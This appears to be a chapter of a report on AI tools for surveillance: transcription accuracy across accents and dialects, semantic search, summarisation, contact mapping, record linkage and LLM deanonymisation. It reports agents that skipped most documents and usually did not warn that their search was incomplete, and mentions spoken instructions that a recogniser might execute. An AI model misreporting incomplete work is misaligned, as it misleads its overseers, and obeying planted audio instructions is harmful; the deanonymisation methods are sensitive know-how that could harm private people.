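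The accuracy of speech recognition still varies with accent. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) hired speakers of fourteen kinds of English to improvise about 129 hours of customer-service calls for *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. The most accurate freely available model had an error rate of 4.7 per cent on Australian speakers and 11.1 per cent on Scottish ones. An older model, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, made errors on 11 per cent of words from speakers of General American and 33 per cent from Indian speakers.

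Intercepted calls are probably harder to transcribe than these call-centre recordings, because most of the call-centre speakers sat in quiet homes and none was trying to avoid attention. In 2009 the British officials reported that models trained on public data had an error rate about 20 percentage points higher on the American English that the NSA monitored than on public test recordings. Training on the monitored speech closed about two thirds of that gap. Agencies don't publish current figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap remains.

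Poor audio raises error rates sharply. In a set of Mandarin tests in *ContextASR-Bench* (2025), seven recognisers had error rates of 3 to 8 per cent when the microphone was close to the speaker and 14 to 33 per cent when it was far away. Distance matters more for a hidden microphone than for a tapped phone. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) ran a contest, described in *NADI 2026*, on Arabic dialect recordings degraded to imitate a very poor connection, worse than a normal phone line. The winning entry had an error rate of 43 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for Whisper large-v3 used without adaptation.

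Arabic also shows how much dialect matters. People write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk to each other in regional dialects, which differ in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. In October 2026 Khaled and colleagues tested twelve speech recognisers on 120 hours of speech in the standard language and eight dialects. The table gives word error rates, in per cent, for three of them.

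| Variety | EchoNova Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | OpenAI Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Egyptian | 9.5 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Saudi | 14.7 | 16.9 | 31.1 |
| Omani | 16.1 | 20.4 | 33.9 |
| Syrian | 20.2 | 20.0 | 39.6 |
| Lebanese | 25.0 | 23.1 | 45.4 |

EchoNova built both the test and the recogniser that came first overall, so its narrow lead over Microsoft calls for some caution. Regardless of the ranking, all twelve systems did best on the standard language and far worse on Lebanese, where the weakest had an error rate of 57 per cent.

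Error rates were higher in other tests of similar speech. *Almieyar* (2026), which recorded dialect speakers describing pictures, found that leading systems had error rates of about 36 per cent on Gulf Arabic. In *Arab Voices* (2026), the best of fourteen models had an error rate of 11 per cent on one set of Syrian recordings and 48 per cent on another, from Damascus. An agency therefore learns little from an error rate for "Arabic", or even for "Syrian Arabic", about how well the software will handle a particular call. To judge how well it would handle the Marseille shopkeeper's call to Aden, the agency would have to test it on Yemeni Arabic, which is not among EchoNova's eight dialects.

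Many people also switch languages in mid-sentence. Software transcribes this well when both languages are widely used in commerce. In *CoSE-E* (2026), a test on business speech, a commercial recogniser had error rates between 2 and 7 per cent on English mixed with Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which tested English mixed with Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, some models added so much text that their error rates passed 100 per cent. The eight systems that kept closer to the audio got 33 to 46 per cent of the English words wrong and at least 96.6 per cent of the Yoruba words, so an analyst would get a poor transcript of the English and almost none of the Yoruba.

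Results are also poor for languages with little transcribed speech to learn from. In a small test of Ghanaian languages, with 50 samples per dataset, *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) reported error rates of 54 to 75 per cent for models built for each language. Google's general-purpose Gemma models had error rates from 97 to more than 300 per cent, so they were adding words that nobody had said. Good scores can also be misleading. In *AfriVox-v2* (2026), some models did better on spontaneous Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on scripted speech, probably because their training data resembled the spontaneous recordings.

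### Invented text and mistranslation

Speech recognition software sometimes transcribes a word wrongly and sometimes writes words that correspond to nothing in the recording. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains these invented words as the transcript losing its connection to the audio. In tests on two recognisers, skipping the encoder's last layer changed the output on nearly every utterance, while skipping middle layers made little difference. The last layer seems to be where sound becomes readable as text, so a failure there leaves the decoder with little to go on except likely word sequences. The experiment shows how invented words become possible, but not everything that triggers them.

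Speech recognisers invent words when transcribing real speech, as well as silence or noise. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to clips from companies' earnings calls and marked invented words in the output of seven leading recognisers. Between 21 and 44 per cent of each system's transcripts contained some. These rates are far above normal because the researchers picked clips on which the systems disagreed. About 55 per cent of the inventions came from each system's ten most common phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "yes". In a surveillance transcript, an invented "yes" could make a silent suspect appear to have agreed to something. The best detector tested found 59 per cent of the affected transcripts, and only about half of the transcripts it flagged contained invented words.

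On more ordinary clips, long passages of invented text are rare. In EchoNova's test, 131 of Whisper's 53,597 transcripts, about one in 400, were more than five times as long as what the speaker had said. EchoNova's own system produced none that long.

Recognisers built on large language models can also fail by translating a passage they should transcribe, repeating a phrase in a loop, dropping most of the speech, or carrying out an instruction spoken in the recording, according to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026). A caller who suspected machine transcription could speak such an instruction on purpose.

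Translation adds its own errors to those of the transcript. In the Arabic contest, the best system for translating dialect speech into English scored 14 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The system scored 27 on Jordanian speech, 9 on Moroccan and 0.4 on Emirati. BLEU penalises valid rewording, and only a few teams entered, so the score doesn't show the best anyone could do. But it suggests that an analyst should not trust an English version of a dialect call without checking it.

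The analysts who most need machine translation have difficulty checking it. If the speech recogniser drops "not" from a sentence, the translation software will produce fluent English with the opposite meaning. An analyst who doesn't speak the language can't hear the mistake by replaying the call and has to find a linguist.

Software can learn slang from examples. After GCHQ trained Byblos on Northern Irish calls, "craic", an Irish word for fun or gossip, was among the words it recognised best, at 94 per cent. Coded speech is a different problem, because its meaning stays hidden even when every word is recognised and translated correctly. If plotters call an attack a wedding, accurate software will transcribe and translate the word as "wedding". The analyst needs other information to see through the code, such as the fact that nobody in the family is engaged.

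### How errors carry forward

If software gets each word right with probability 0.85, and a mistake on one word doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next, it will get all three words of a three-word name right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). An exact search for the full name would miss nearly four mentions in ten. If the probability for each word were 0.55, close to what the best entries achieved on the degraded Arabic recordings, the search would find only 17 per cent of mentions.

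Repetition recovers much of the loss. If a caller says the name three times, the chance that at least one mention is transcribed correctly is 1 − 0.39³, or about 94 per cent. With the weaker recogniser it is 42 per cent.

Real errors cluster, so they are not independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the first word of a speaker's turn was wrong 28 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model and settings. A bad line also affects a whole call. Suppose half the calls are clear, with 95 per cent of words right, and half are poor, with 75 per cent. The average is still 85 per cent, and the chance that a single mention of the name is transcribed correctly rises slightly, to 64 per cent. But the chance of getting at least one of three mentions right falls from 94 to 90 per cent, because a poor line affects all three. Names also tend to be harder than common words, since they may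 never have appeared in the software's training data. The software may then misspell a name the same way every time, so an exact search fails until an analyst discovers the misspelling and searches for that.

Searching by sound helps with names. The software stores the likely phonemes of each recording, converts the analyst's search term into phonemes and ranks the passages that come closest. The name doesn't have to be in the software's vocabulary or have an agreed spelling. By 2006 the NSA was developing a version for more than 90 languages, which combined sounds specific to each language with sounds common to many. Searching by sound produces extra false hits, especially for short words that resemble parts of others. A text search that tolerates a few wrong letters works similarly. The winning entry on the degraded Arabic recordings got 43 per cent of words wrong but only 20 per cent of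 characters, so many of its wrong words were nearly right.

Speech recognition is far less accurate in some languages than in others, largely because of money. According to the NSA's 2006 article, companies saw no profit in most of the languages that interested the agency. In 2009 the British officials paid about £1,500 to transcribe each hour of speech for training, and they needed hundreds of hours to bring error rates down to between 30 and 40 per cent. Inconsistent spelling also causes errors, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and the software learns from annotators who write the same word differently. Scoring then counts some acceptable spellings as errors, so the published error rates are somewhat too high.

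Suppose a tenth of the invented country's people speak a minority language, and software gets 55 per cent of their words right, against 85 per cent for everyone else. If people in both groups mention a wanted man equally often, a search for his three-word name finds 61 per cent of the majority's mentions and 17 per cent of the minority's. An analyst who counted the hits could wrongly conclude that the man had few contacts in the minority. Members of the minority could still attract attention, though, because garbled transcripts also contain words that nobody said, and some of those will match a search.

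More training data would reduce the difference, and training on one dialect can improve recognition of related ones. Omani speech made up less than 2 per cent of EchoNova's dialect-labelled Arabic training data, yet the company's error rate was well below its rate for Syrian or Lebanese. Sullivan and colleagues want recognition to work equally well for all Arabic speakers, and acknowledge that the same improvements could serve surveillance.

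## Searching and summarising messages by meaning

Emails and text messages reach an agency as text, and speech recognition adds rough transcripts of calls. An analyst can search this store for exact words or selectors, train a classifier to sort messages by topic, or ask a question in ordinary language using software that searches by meaning.

### Keywords and classifiers

Keyword search works like the index of a book. For each word, phone number or email address, the software keeps a list of the messages containing it, so it can answer a query almost instantly. The analyst can see why each result came up, and repeating a query on the same data gives the same results. But people often discuss a subject without using the word she typed. She can add synonyms, though she has to think of them, and each one brings in more irrelevant messages.

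A classifier can learn which combinations of words mark a topic, so the searcher does not have to guess the right word. Lawyers use classifiers to find the documents that a lawsuit obliges their client to hand over. This work, called e-discovery, is probably the closest public parallel to sifting intercepted email. Researchers score it by recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3 to 1.5 per cent were relevant to each topic. One software-assisted review had 86.5 per cent recall and 67.3 per cent precision, and another had 69.2 per cent recall and 88.4 per cent precision.

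Language models have not made classifiers obsolete. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that a language-model tool found 88 per cent of the relevant documents among 45,004 from the opioid industry, against 64 per cent for a process built on an older classifier. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the firm's data and pointed out that junior lawyers had discarded some of the documents the classifier found, while nobody had filtered the language model's results. The difference nearly vanished when the two were compared on equal terms. Another classifier, trained on 2,000 documents that the lawyers had labelled, did about as well as the language model and needed only seconds of computing once software had converted the text into numbers. Cormack and Grossman devised that classifier's training method themselves. The test sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so small differences between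 the tools mean little.

The labelling is the main drawback. At one document a minute, 2,000 labels take 33 hours, and each new topic needs new labels.

### How semantic search works

Semantic search needs neither the right keyword nor labelled examples. Suppose an analyst in the invented country is looking for people smugglers, and asks, "Who is taking people over the border illegally?" The store includes these three messages:

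| Message | Contains "smuggling" or "border"? | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A. "He wants four hundred each. We cross by the river on Thursday, after the patrol goes past." | No | 0.96 |
| B. "The river boat is forty each and leaves at noon on Thursday." | No | 0.64 |
| C. "Did you see the news? They caught a man smuggling cigarettes at the border." | Yes | 0.48 |

A keyword search returns C, which is useless, and misses A.

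Before anyone can run a semantic search, software cuts the stored text into passages, and a neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's developers trained it to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers. Passages with similar meanings therefore get similar vectors even if they share no words.

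When the analyst types her question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software compares it with the stored ones. The similarities in the table come from made-up vectors of three numbers each. The question is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and message A is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Message B, at (0, 0.8, 0.6), scores 0.64, and message C, at (0.8, 0, 0.6), scores 0.48.

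The software retrieves the nearest passages, often about ten, and gives them to a large language model along with the question. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used. It could report that message A describes a paid river crossing timed to avoid a patrol, and leave out message B because the price and departure time fit an ordinary ferry. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In newer versions, called agents, the language model also decides what to search for and whether to search again.

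*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, 2026) gives a similar example. An analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could pick out someone who never writes the word "protest". Because no one typed that person's name, legal rules that apply only when an analyst types a name would not cover the search.

### Schneier's argument

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom he talked to and what he bought. A detective hired to spy bugs the target's home or phone and reports what the target said.

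Surveillance once meant following people around. Then phones, payment cards and websites began to record the same facts automatically, and storage became cheap enough to keep them. Spying on conversations still required people to listen and make sense of them. Schneier argues that summarisation removes this limit. A language model can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, sort millions of conversations by topic, and show an agency who is talking about what, including in old recordings. He restated the argument in *AI and Spying* (2025). In both versions he concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but adds that people do too, and that software improves quickly and can run in millions of copies.

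His premise about labour fits the record at GCHQ and the NSA, where analysts examined only a small part of the calls and messages they held. But software had reduced the labour needed before language models arrived. The NSA's keyword search found the Mexico City bomb call in under four minutes, and by 2009 lawyers' software could sort half a million emails by topic. Those methods needed someone to choose the words or label the examples for each topic. An analyst can ask a language model a new question without that preparation.

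How much this helps depends on the question. One of Schneier's examples, checking whether anybody told a particular person to do something, is a lookup. At 150 words a minute, a suspect's three hours of calls in the past month come to 27,000 words, or about 36,000 tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. Some models accept a million tokens at once, enough for all of these calls. Adding three hours of calls from each of his twenty contacts would bring the total to about 760,000 tokens, where results are less dependable. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' performance declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and beyond that some deteriorated far more than others. An agency could avoid the problem by giving the model one call at a time.

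Schneier also imagines asking for everyone who is plotting a crime, or everyone who has discussed a topic in the past month. These requests are much harder because the invented country's million hours of calls a day amount to about 12 billion tokens, which is 12,000 times the largest input a model accepts. Either a search has to select what the model reads, or many copies of the model have to read all the calls between them.

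### What searches of large collections miss

Searching by meaning gets less accurate as a collection grows, because more passages nearly match. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, used the same 483 questions while enlarging the collection in stages from 64,000 to 326 million tokens. They included near misses, such as a document about the right subject but the wrong year. In the smallest collections, the best embedding model placed 93 per cent of the needed documents in its top ten results. In the largest, it placed 68 per cent. When a question needed several documents, the model's chance of retrieving all of them fell from 80 to 30 per cent. The invented country's calls would fill the largest collection in about forty minutes.

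Search works better on easier material. *As We May Search* (2026) used 200 questions from a standard web-search dataset. Recall in the top ten results stayed above 90 per cent for collections of up to 100,000 documents, and vector search beat keyword search.

Better training cannot fix some failures, because they come from the geometry of vectors. If each vector held only one number, messages P, Q and R would sit along a line, in that order. A question would also land on the line, and the two messages nearest to it could be P and Q or Q and R, but never P and R. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that a vector's length always limits which sets of documents a search can return. The paper introduced LIMIT, a test of simple questions that strong embedding models fail. *Can Language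 Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports results for one such model on LIMIT, where each question has two right documents. The model put 30 per cent of the right documents in its top five when it searched 46 documents, and 4 per cent when it searched 5,000.

Exact search therefore remains useful, and a language model can supply synonyms that an analyst might not think of. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents 116 questions about stored conversation histories. The agents generally answered more accurately with exact text search than with vector search, though the scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) enlarged a collection of about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, keyword search scored better and vector search scored worse. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the scoring, which counted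 all the added documents as irrelevant because nobody had judged them.

All of these tests measure how well a system finds a few right documents and puts them near the top of a list, but an agency that wants to identify everyone who discussed a topic needs every match. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three leading agents on finding every match in ten collections of court opinions, medical papers, computer programs and other documents. About one document in twenty was a match. The table gives average results on half of each collection for these agents and for GPT-6-Luna, a cheap model that was made to read every document.

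| Method | Recall | Precision | Tokens processed, as a multiple of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol agent | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra agent | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 |
| GPT-6-Luna reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 |

The models had little trouble judging a document once they had read it. On samples of 100 documents, half of them matches, all three agents scored above 92 per cent on a combined measure of precision and recall. When searching the full collections, the two OpenAI agents read a few documents and wrote rules to filter the rest. They never opened most of the matches they missed, and their recall fell to about half. In 184 of their 200 runs, they did not warn in their final message that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 mostly handed out the documents to copies of a smaller model. This kept its recall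 high but cost about eleven times as much as having GPT-6-Luna read everything.

These results support Schneier in one respect. Software can search an entire collection and find about four fifths of the relevant material without anyone labelling examples. But an agency has to pay for the software to read everything, because an agent that chooses what to read may skip most of the collection.

### What summaries leave out and invent

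Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models from 2025 and earlier on 1,800 conversations, including meetings, medical consultations and everyday chat. The best overall, GPT-5, included 82 per cent of the key facts, and the conversations supported 96 per cent of its statements. The models made the most unsupported statements when summarising informal chats between two people, which an agency would mostly be summarising. In those chats, 93 per cent of GPT-5's statements were supported, and the text had no transcription errors. With 7 per cent of statements unsupported, a model that wrote ten statements about each of the invented country's 15 million daily calls would produce about 10 million unsupported statements a day.

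Summaries that draw on many documents omit much more. For a contest run by the American standards agency NIST, systems wrote short English reports from four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, with a citation for each claim. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system covered more than 23 per cent of the facts the assessors wanted when the scoring was mainly human. Reports were limited to 2,000 characters, and a fact counted only if the cited document fully supported it. When software scored the same reports, the best coverage was 50 per cent. The system with the most accurate citations had 64 per cent of its sentences fully supported. Lawrie and colleagues nevertheless think that accurate citation is nearly solved for systems that check their own citations, and that coverage is the harder problem.

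Citations to web pages have been less reliable than they look. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then used another language model to check each cited page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent of the pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which 78 to 94 per cent of citations supported the claim. Onweller's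 figures are lower partly because the test counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was merely unclear.

An analyst can catch a bad citation by comparing the claim with the cited message, and can discard the claim if they don't match.

### Why nobody sees what a search missed

Good evidence supports Schneier's reply that people make mistakes too. In the opioid case, junior lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of the ones they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman cite studies of other cases in which pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16 to 35 per cent of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. Unlike different people, though, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model overlooked a dialect or a turn of phrase, a million copies would overlook it in every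 call.

Checking a program's results cannot show how many relevant messages it missed. Suppose a program flags 1,500 of a country's 15 million daily calls, and analysts who listen to them find that 300 matter, a precision of 20 per cent. The analysts would hear the same 1,500 calls whether the program had missed another 300 that matter, for a recall of 50 per cent, or another 2,700, for a recall of 10 per cent.

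Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved this in general terms. Judging what a system passes on measures its precision, but shows only that its recall is above some minimum, which is usually very low. Checking whether several programs agree doesn't help, because they may share a bias. Without assumptions about the programs, the only remedy is to judge a random sample of what they discarded. In one of the paper's examples, a conference has set aside 800 of 1,000 submitted papers. Reading a random 192 of the 800 is enough to estimate how many good papers it missed to within 50, or 5 per cent of all submissions.

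Calls that matter are much rarer than good papers. If the program discarded 15 million calls and 300 of them mattered, listeners would have to hear about 50,000 discarded calls to expect to find one that did. At four minutes a call, that would take more than 3,300 hours, or 667 shifts. An agency that bought the software because it had too few listeners would struggle to spare that many shifts to find out how well it worked.

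Comparing two independent searches takes less work but gives a rougher estimate of how many relevant messages were missed. Suppose a keyword search and a semantic search each find 30 relevant messages that the other misses, and both find another 6. The semantic search found 6 of the keyword search's 36, or one in six. If it finds one in six of all relevant messages, its own 36 imply a total of 216. The two searches together found 66, so they would have missed 150. Chang and Zhang show that 150 is a minimum as long as messages found by one search are at least as likely as other messages to be found by the second. That condition can fail if the two searches are good at finding different kinds of message.

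Researchers who screened academic papers for a literature review ran into the same problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four screening methods all rejected 209 records, so nobody fetched the full papers. A later run with another model kept 13 of the 209, and a second look at those 13 found two that should have gone forward and would otherwise have been missed.

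### Sourcing standards

American intelligence reports must meet the standards in Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206. Analysts must document the source of each claim, describe how credible that source is, and separate what they know from what they infer. Readers must be able to look up the sources themselves. Just Security argues that it is hard to see how a language model could comply. A model generates text from statistical patterns across its training data, so nobody can reliably trace a statement to the material behind it, and it may answer the same question differently the next time.

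A system that retrieves documents can still give different answers when asked the same question again. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, 2026) put 739 questions about software products to a working question-answering system, ten times each. The system retrieved the right page at least once for 69.4 per cent of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9 per cent. About a quarter of the pairs of answers to the same question differed in substance, most often because the model had planned its searches differently. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other even though the two runs had followed the same steps.

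The usual reply is that retrieval supplies citations, so a claim rests on a stored message and not on the model's training data. Just Security acknowledges this but calls retrieval's effectiveness in intelligence work "unproven", and notes that the government has not disclosed whether it uses the technique. The reply is a good one for positive findings, because the standards apply to the finished report, which an analyst can write after reading the original message and judging its source. It then doesn't matter that the model might have worded its answer differently. The danger is that the analyst won't read the original. Just Security cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and a fluent answer with a working link encourages that trust.

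If a language model finds no messages about a plot, the analyst has no cited message to check, and a second run might find one. This limits its use for ruling people out, which was part of why reviewers valued bulk data. A keyword search for a phone number can support that kind of conclusion, because the software checks every record and another analyst can repeat the search.

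## Linking scattered records to named people

A successful search gives an analyst a message with a phone number or account name, but often no person's name. To identify the sender, she has to connect the message with other records, such as the sender's contacts, matching details in other databases, and the sender's other writing.

### Mapping contacts

Contact mapping needs only metadata. The analyst starts from one number, the seed, and software lists every number in contact with it. The NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report* describes those numbers as one hop from the seed, and the numbers in contact with them as two hops away. PCLOB, the oversight board that reviewed the NSA's phone-records programme, said the purpose of contact mapping was to map an attacker's network or find links between the attacker and people the agency already knows.

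The list grows quickly because each hop adds the contacts of everyone added in the previous one. If everyone has 40 contacts and nobody's contacts overlap, the first hop adds 40 people, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000, or 65,640 in total. Real contacts overlap because friends know each other's friends. If half of each person's contacts were already on the list, the three hops would add 40, 800 and 16,000 people.

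Phone numbers that very many people call increase how many people a search of call records can reach. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) examined phone logs from hundreds of volunteers, only two of whom had ever called each other. Yet more than 90 per cent of the volunteers were connected through other numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail line alone joined 17.5 per cent of them, and delivery firms and spam callers had the same effect. The NSA could follow three hops at the time, and in simulations based on these logs, three hops from one volunteer usually reached most of the others. Court opinions indicated that NSA staff could discard these shared numbers but did not have to. Congress later limited the NSA to two hops. A larger Stanford study of more than 800 volunteers, described in Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal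 information* (2016), estimated that two hops from one phone could still reach about 25,000 people, fifteen times the 1,640 that the simple calculation gives.

Staff could not listen to the calls of everyone on a list that long, so the list is useful mainly for comparison with other lists. Suppose two suspects in the invented country have 40 contacts each. If people chose contacts at random from 20 million, the chance that the two suspects had one in common would be about 1 in 12,500, so a shared contact is worth investigating. It is much weaker evidence of a link if the suspects live in the same town, and no evidence if the contact is a pizza shop.

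Calling patterns can also reveal a suspect's new phone. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* tested this on 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier. A model took a week of a person's calls and texts, along with those of their contacts, and searched for the same person in records from earlier weeks. It picked the right subscriber 52.4 per cent of the time, using only the pattern of communication.

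### Weighing evidence that two records match

To put a name to a number, an agency can compare it with phone contracts, tax files or passport records. Entity resolution means deciding whether records from different sources refer to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard statistical theory in 1969. In its simplest form, each matching field multiplies the odds that two records belong to one person by

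chance of a match if they are the same person ÷ chance of a match if they are different people.

Suppose a phone contract in the invented country belongs to Maria Costa, born in 1985, of Harbour district, and an analyst finds a tax record with the same details. The country has 20 million people with one tax record each, so before the analyst compares any fields, the odds that a given tax record belongs to the phone's owner are 1 to 20 million. Assume for now that the records contain no errors.

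| Matching field | Share of people with the same value | Odds after the match |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 20,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 50 | 1 to 400 |
| Home district | 1 in 100 | 1 to 4 |

The name, birth year and district all match, yet the tax record probably belongs to somebody else. About four other people in the country should share all three, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that this record is the right one. If the full date of birth also matched, the odds that it is the right record would rise 365-fold, to about 91 to 1. If only one person in a million had the name, the original three fields would give odds of 250 to 1.

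Errors in the records weaken the evidence from both matches and mismatches. If one record in ten has an old address, a matching district multiplies the odds by 90 instead of 100 (0.9 ÷ 0.01), and a different district divides them by about ten instead of ruling the match out.

Multiplying the fields also assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose the name is common among a minority that lives mostly in Harbour, so that one Harbour resident in a hundred has it. Of the district's 200,000 people, 4,000 were born in 1985, and about 40 of those share the name. The true odds are close to 1 to 40, ten times worse than in the table. Software that ignored this would most often confuse people from communities that have few surnames and live close together.

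*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) notes that the risk of merging different people's records in large administrative databases grows with the population. A larger population has more people who share a name, so a match that is reliable in a town may not be reliable across a country.

Comparing every phone contract with every tax record would take 400 trillion comparisons. Software therefore sorts the records into blocks, for instance by birth year and the sound of the surname, and compares only records in the same block. If that leaves 20 candidates for each contract, 400 million comparisons remain. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, paid about $450 per million pairs when a large language model did the comparing and $12 when a small model trained on its answers did. At those prices, the 400 million comparisons would cost $180,000 with the large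 model or $4,800 with the small one. Sorting into blocks also misses some true matches, because two records for the same person are never compared if they end up in different blocks.

### Identifying people from what they write

Free text has no columns to compare, but a language model can extract identifying details from it. A man who never gives his name online may still mention his town, his old university and his job. Each detail reduces the number of people he could be, as a birth year does, and rare details reduce it most. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used the same principle to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, giving rare films more weight than popular ones. Their method needed ratings that were already in structured form.

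In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues adapted this approach to ordinary posts. A language model summarises details in a person's posts that could help identify them. An embedding model converts the summaries into vectors, and a search finds the closest candidates. Language models then compare these candidates and choose one or none. The software ranks the proposed matches by confidence and drops the doubtful ones.

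The main test used 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then mixed the accounts with about 89,000 others. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, the method found 45 per cent of the accounts. Vector search alone found 4 per cent, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent.

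Finding someone gets harder as the number of candidates grows. The table shows recall with the threshold set for 90 per cent precision. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Candidates | Full method | Vector search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million | 27% | 0% |

The same trend line gives about 33 per cent for the invented country's 20 million people, but that population is more than 200 times the size of the largest test.

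People who write more are also easier to match. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the site's main film forum and smaller ones, then tried to match the halves using only the films mentioned. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more. In a third dataset, they split each user's history into two periods separated by a year. At 99 per cent precision, they matched about a third of 5,000 users from among 10,000 candidates.

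Everyone in these tests had a match to find, whereas a person who makes an anonymous threat may have no other account. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would find 9 per cent of them at 90 per cent precision, but their data cannot support that figure. Among 10 million people, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them. To be 90 per cent precise, it could produce only ten wrong names, or about one for every million people without a match. The researchers tested just 5,000 people without a match. Even if the method made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,700, which would produce about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 right ones.

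The test subjects were also easy to identify. Some openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were not hiding. Others were single accounts split in two, and the halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for real pseudonymous users, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar.

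Wen and Li (2026) show in *AgentDoxx* that the choice of subjects can greatly affect how often language models identify people. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and had language models with web search try to name those people. The best systems identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. In 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released in redacted form, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true number may be higher, since there was no list of correct answers, but the difference is large.

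When six of the systems kept only the names they had marked as high-confidence, their precision rose from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent. Masking names in the text gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that the systems could solve, at least one system still identified 85 per cent of the people after masking.

Agents can also link search histories to named people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used search logs that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. From about 1.6 million histories, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers could corroborate ten. The chosen histories were unusually revealing, so the one-in-four rate does not show how often the method would work on the others.

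A state would have one advantage over all these researchers, who could find only people with a public profile, because it has registers that list nearly everyone. But its targets would include people who take care to reveal little, and call transcripts would contain errors in the names of places and employers, which are good clues to a person's identity.

### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

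An analyst may want to know what kind of person wrote a message before looking for a name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked for three guesses at traits such as where the author lived or which of five income bands they were in. A survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that GPT-4's top guess matched human annotators' labels 84.6 per cent of the time, across eight traits and 520 profiles. The survey concluded that the models speed up something people could already do.

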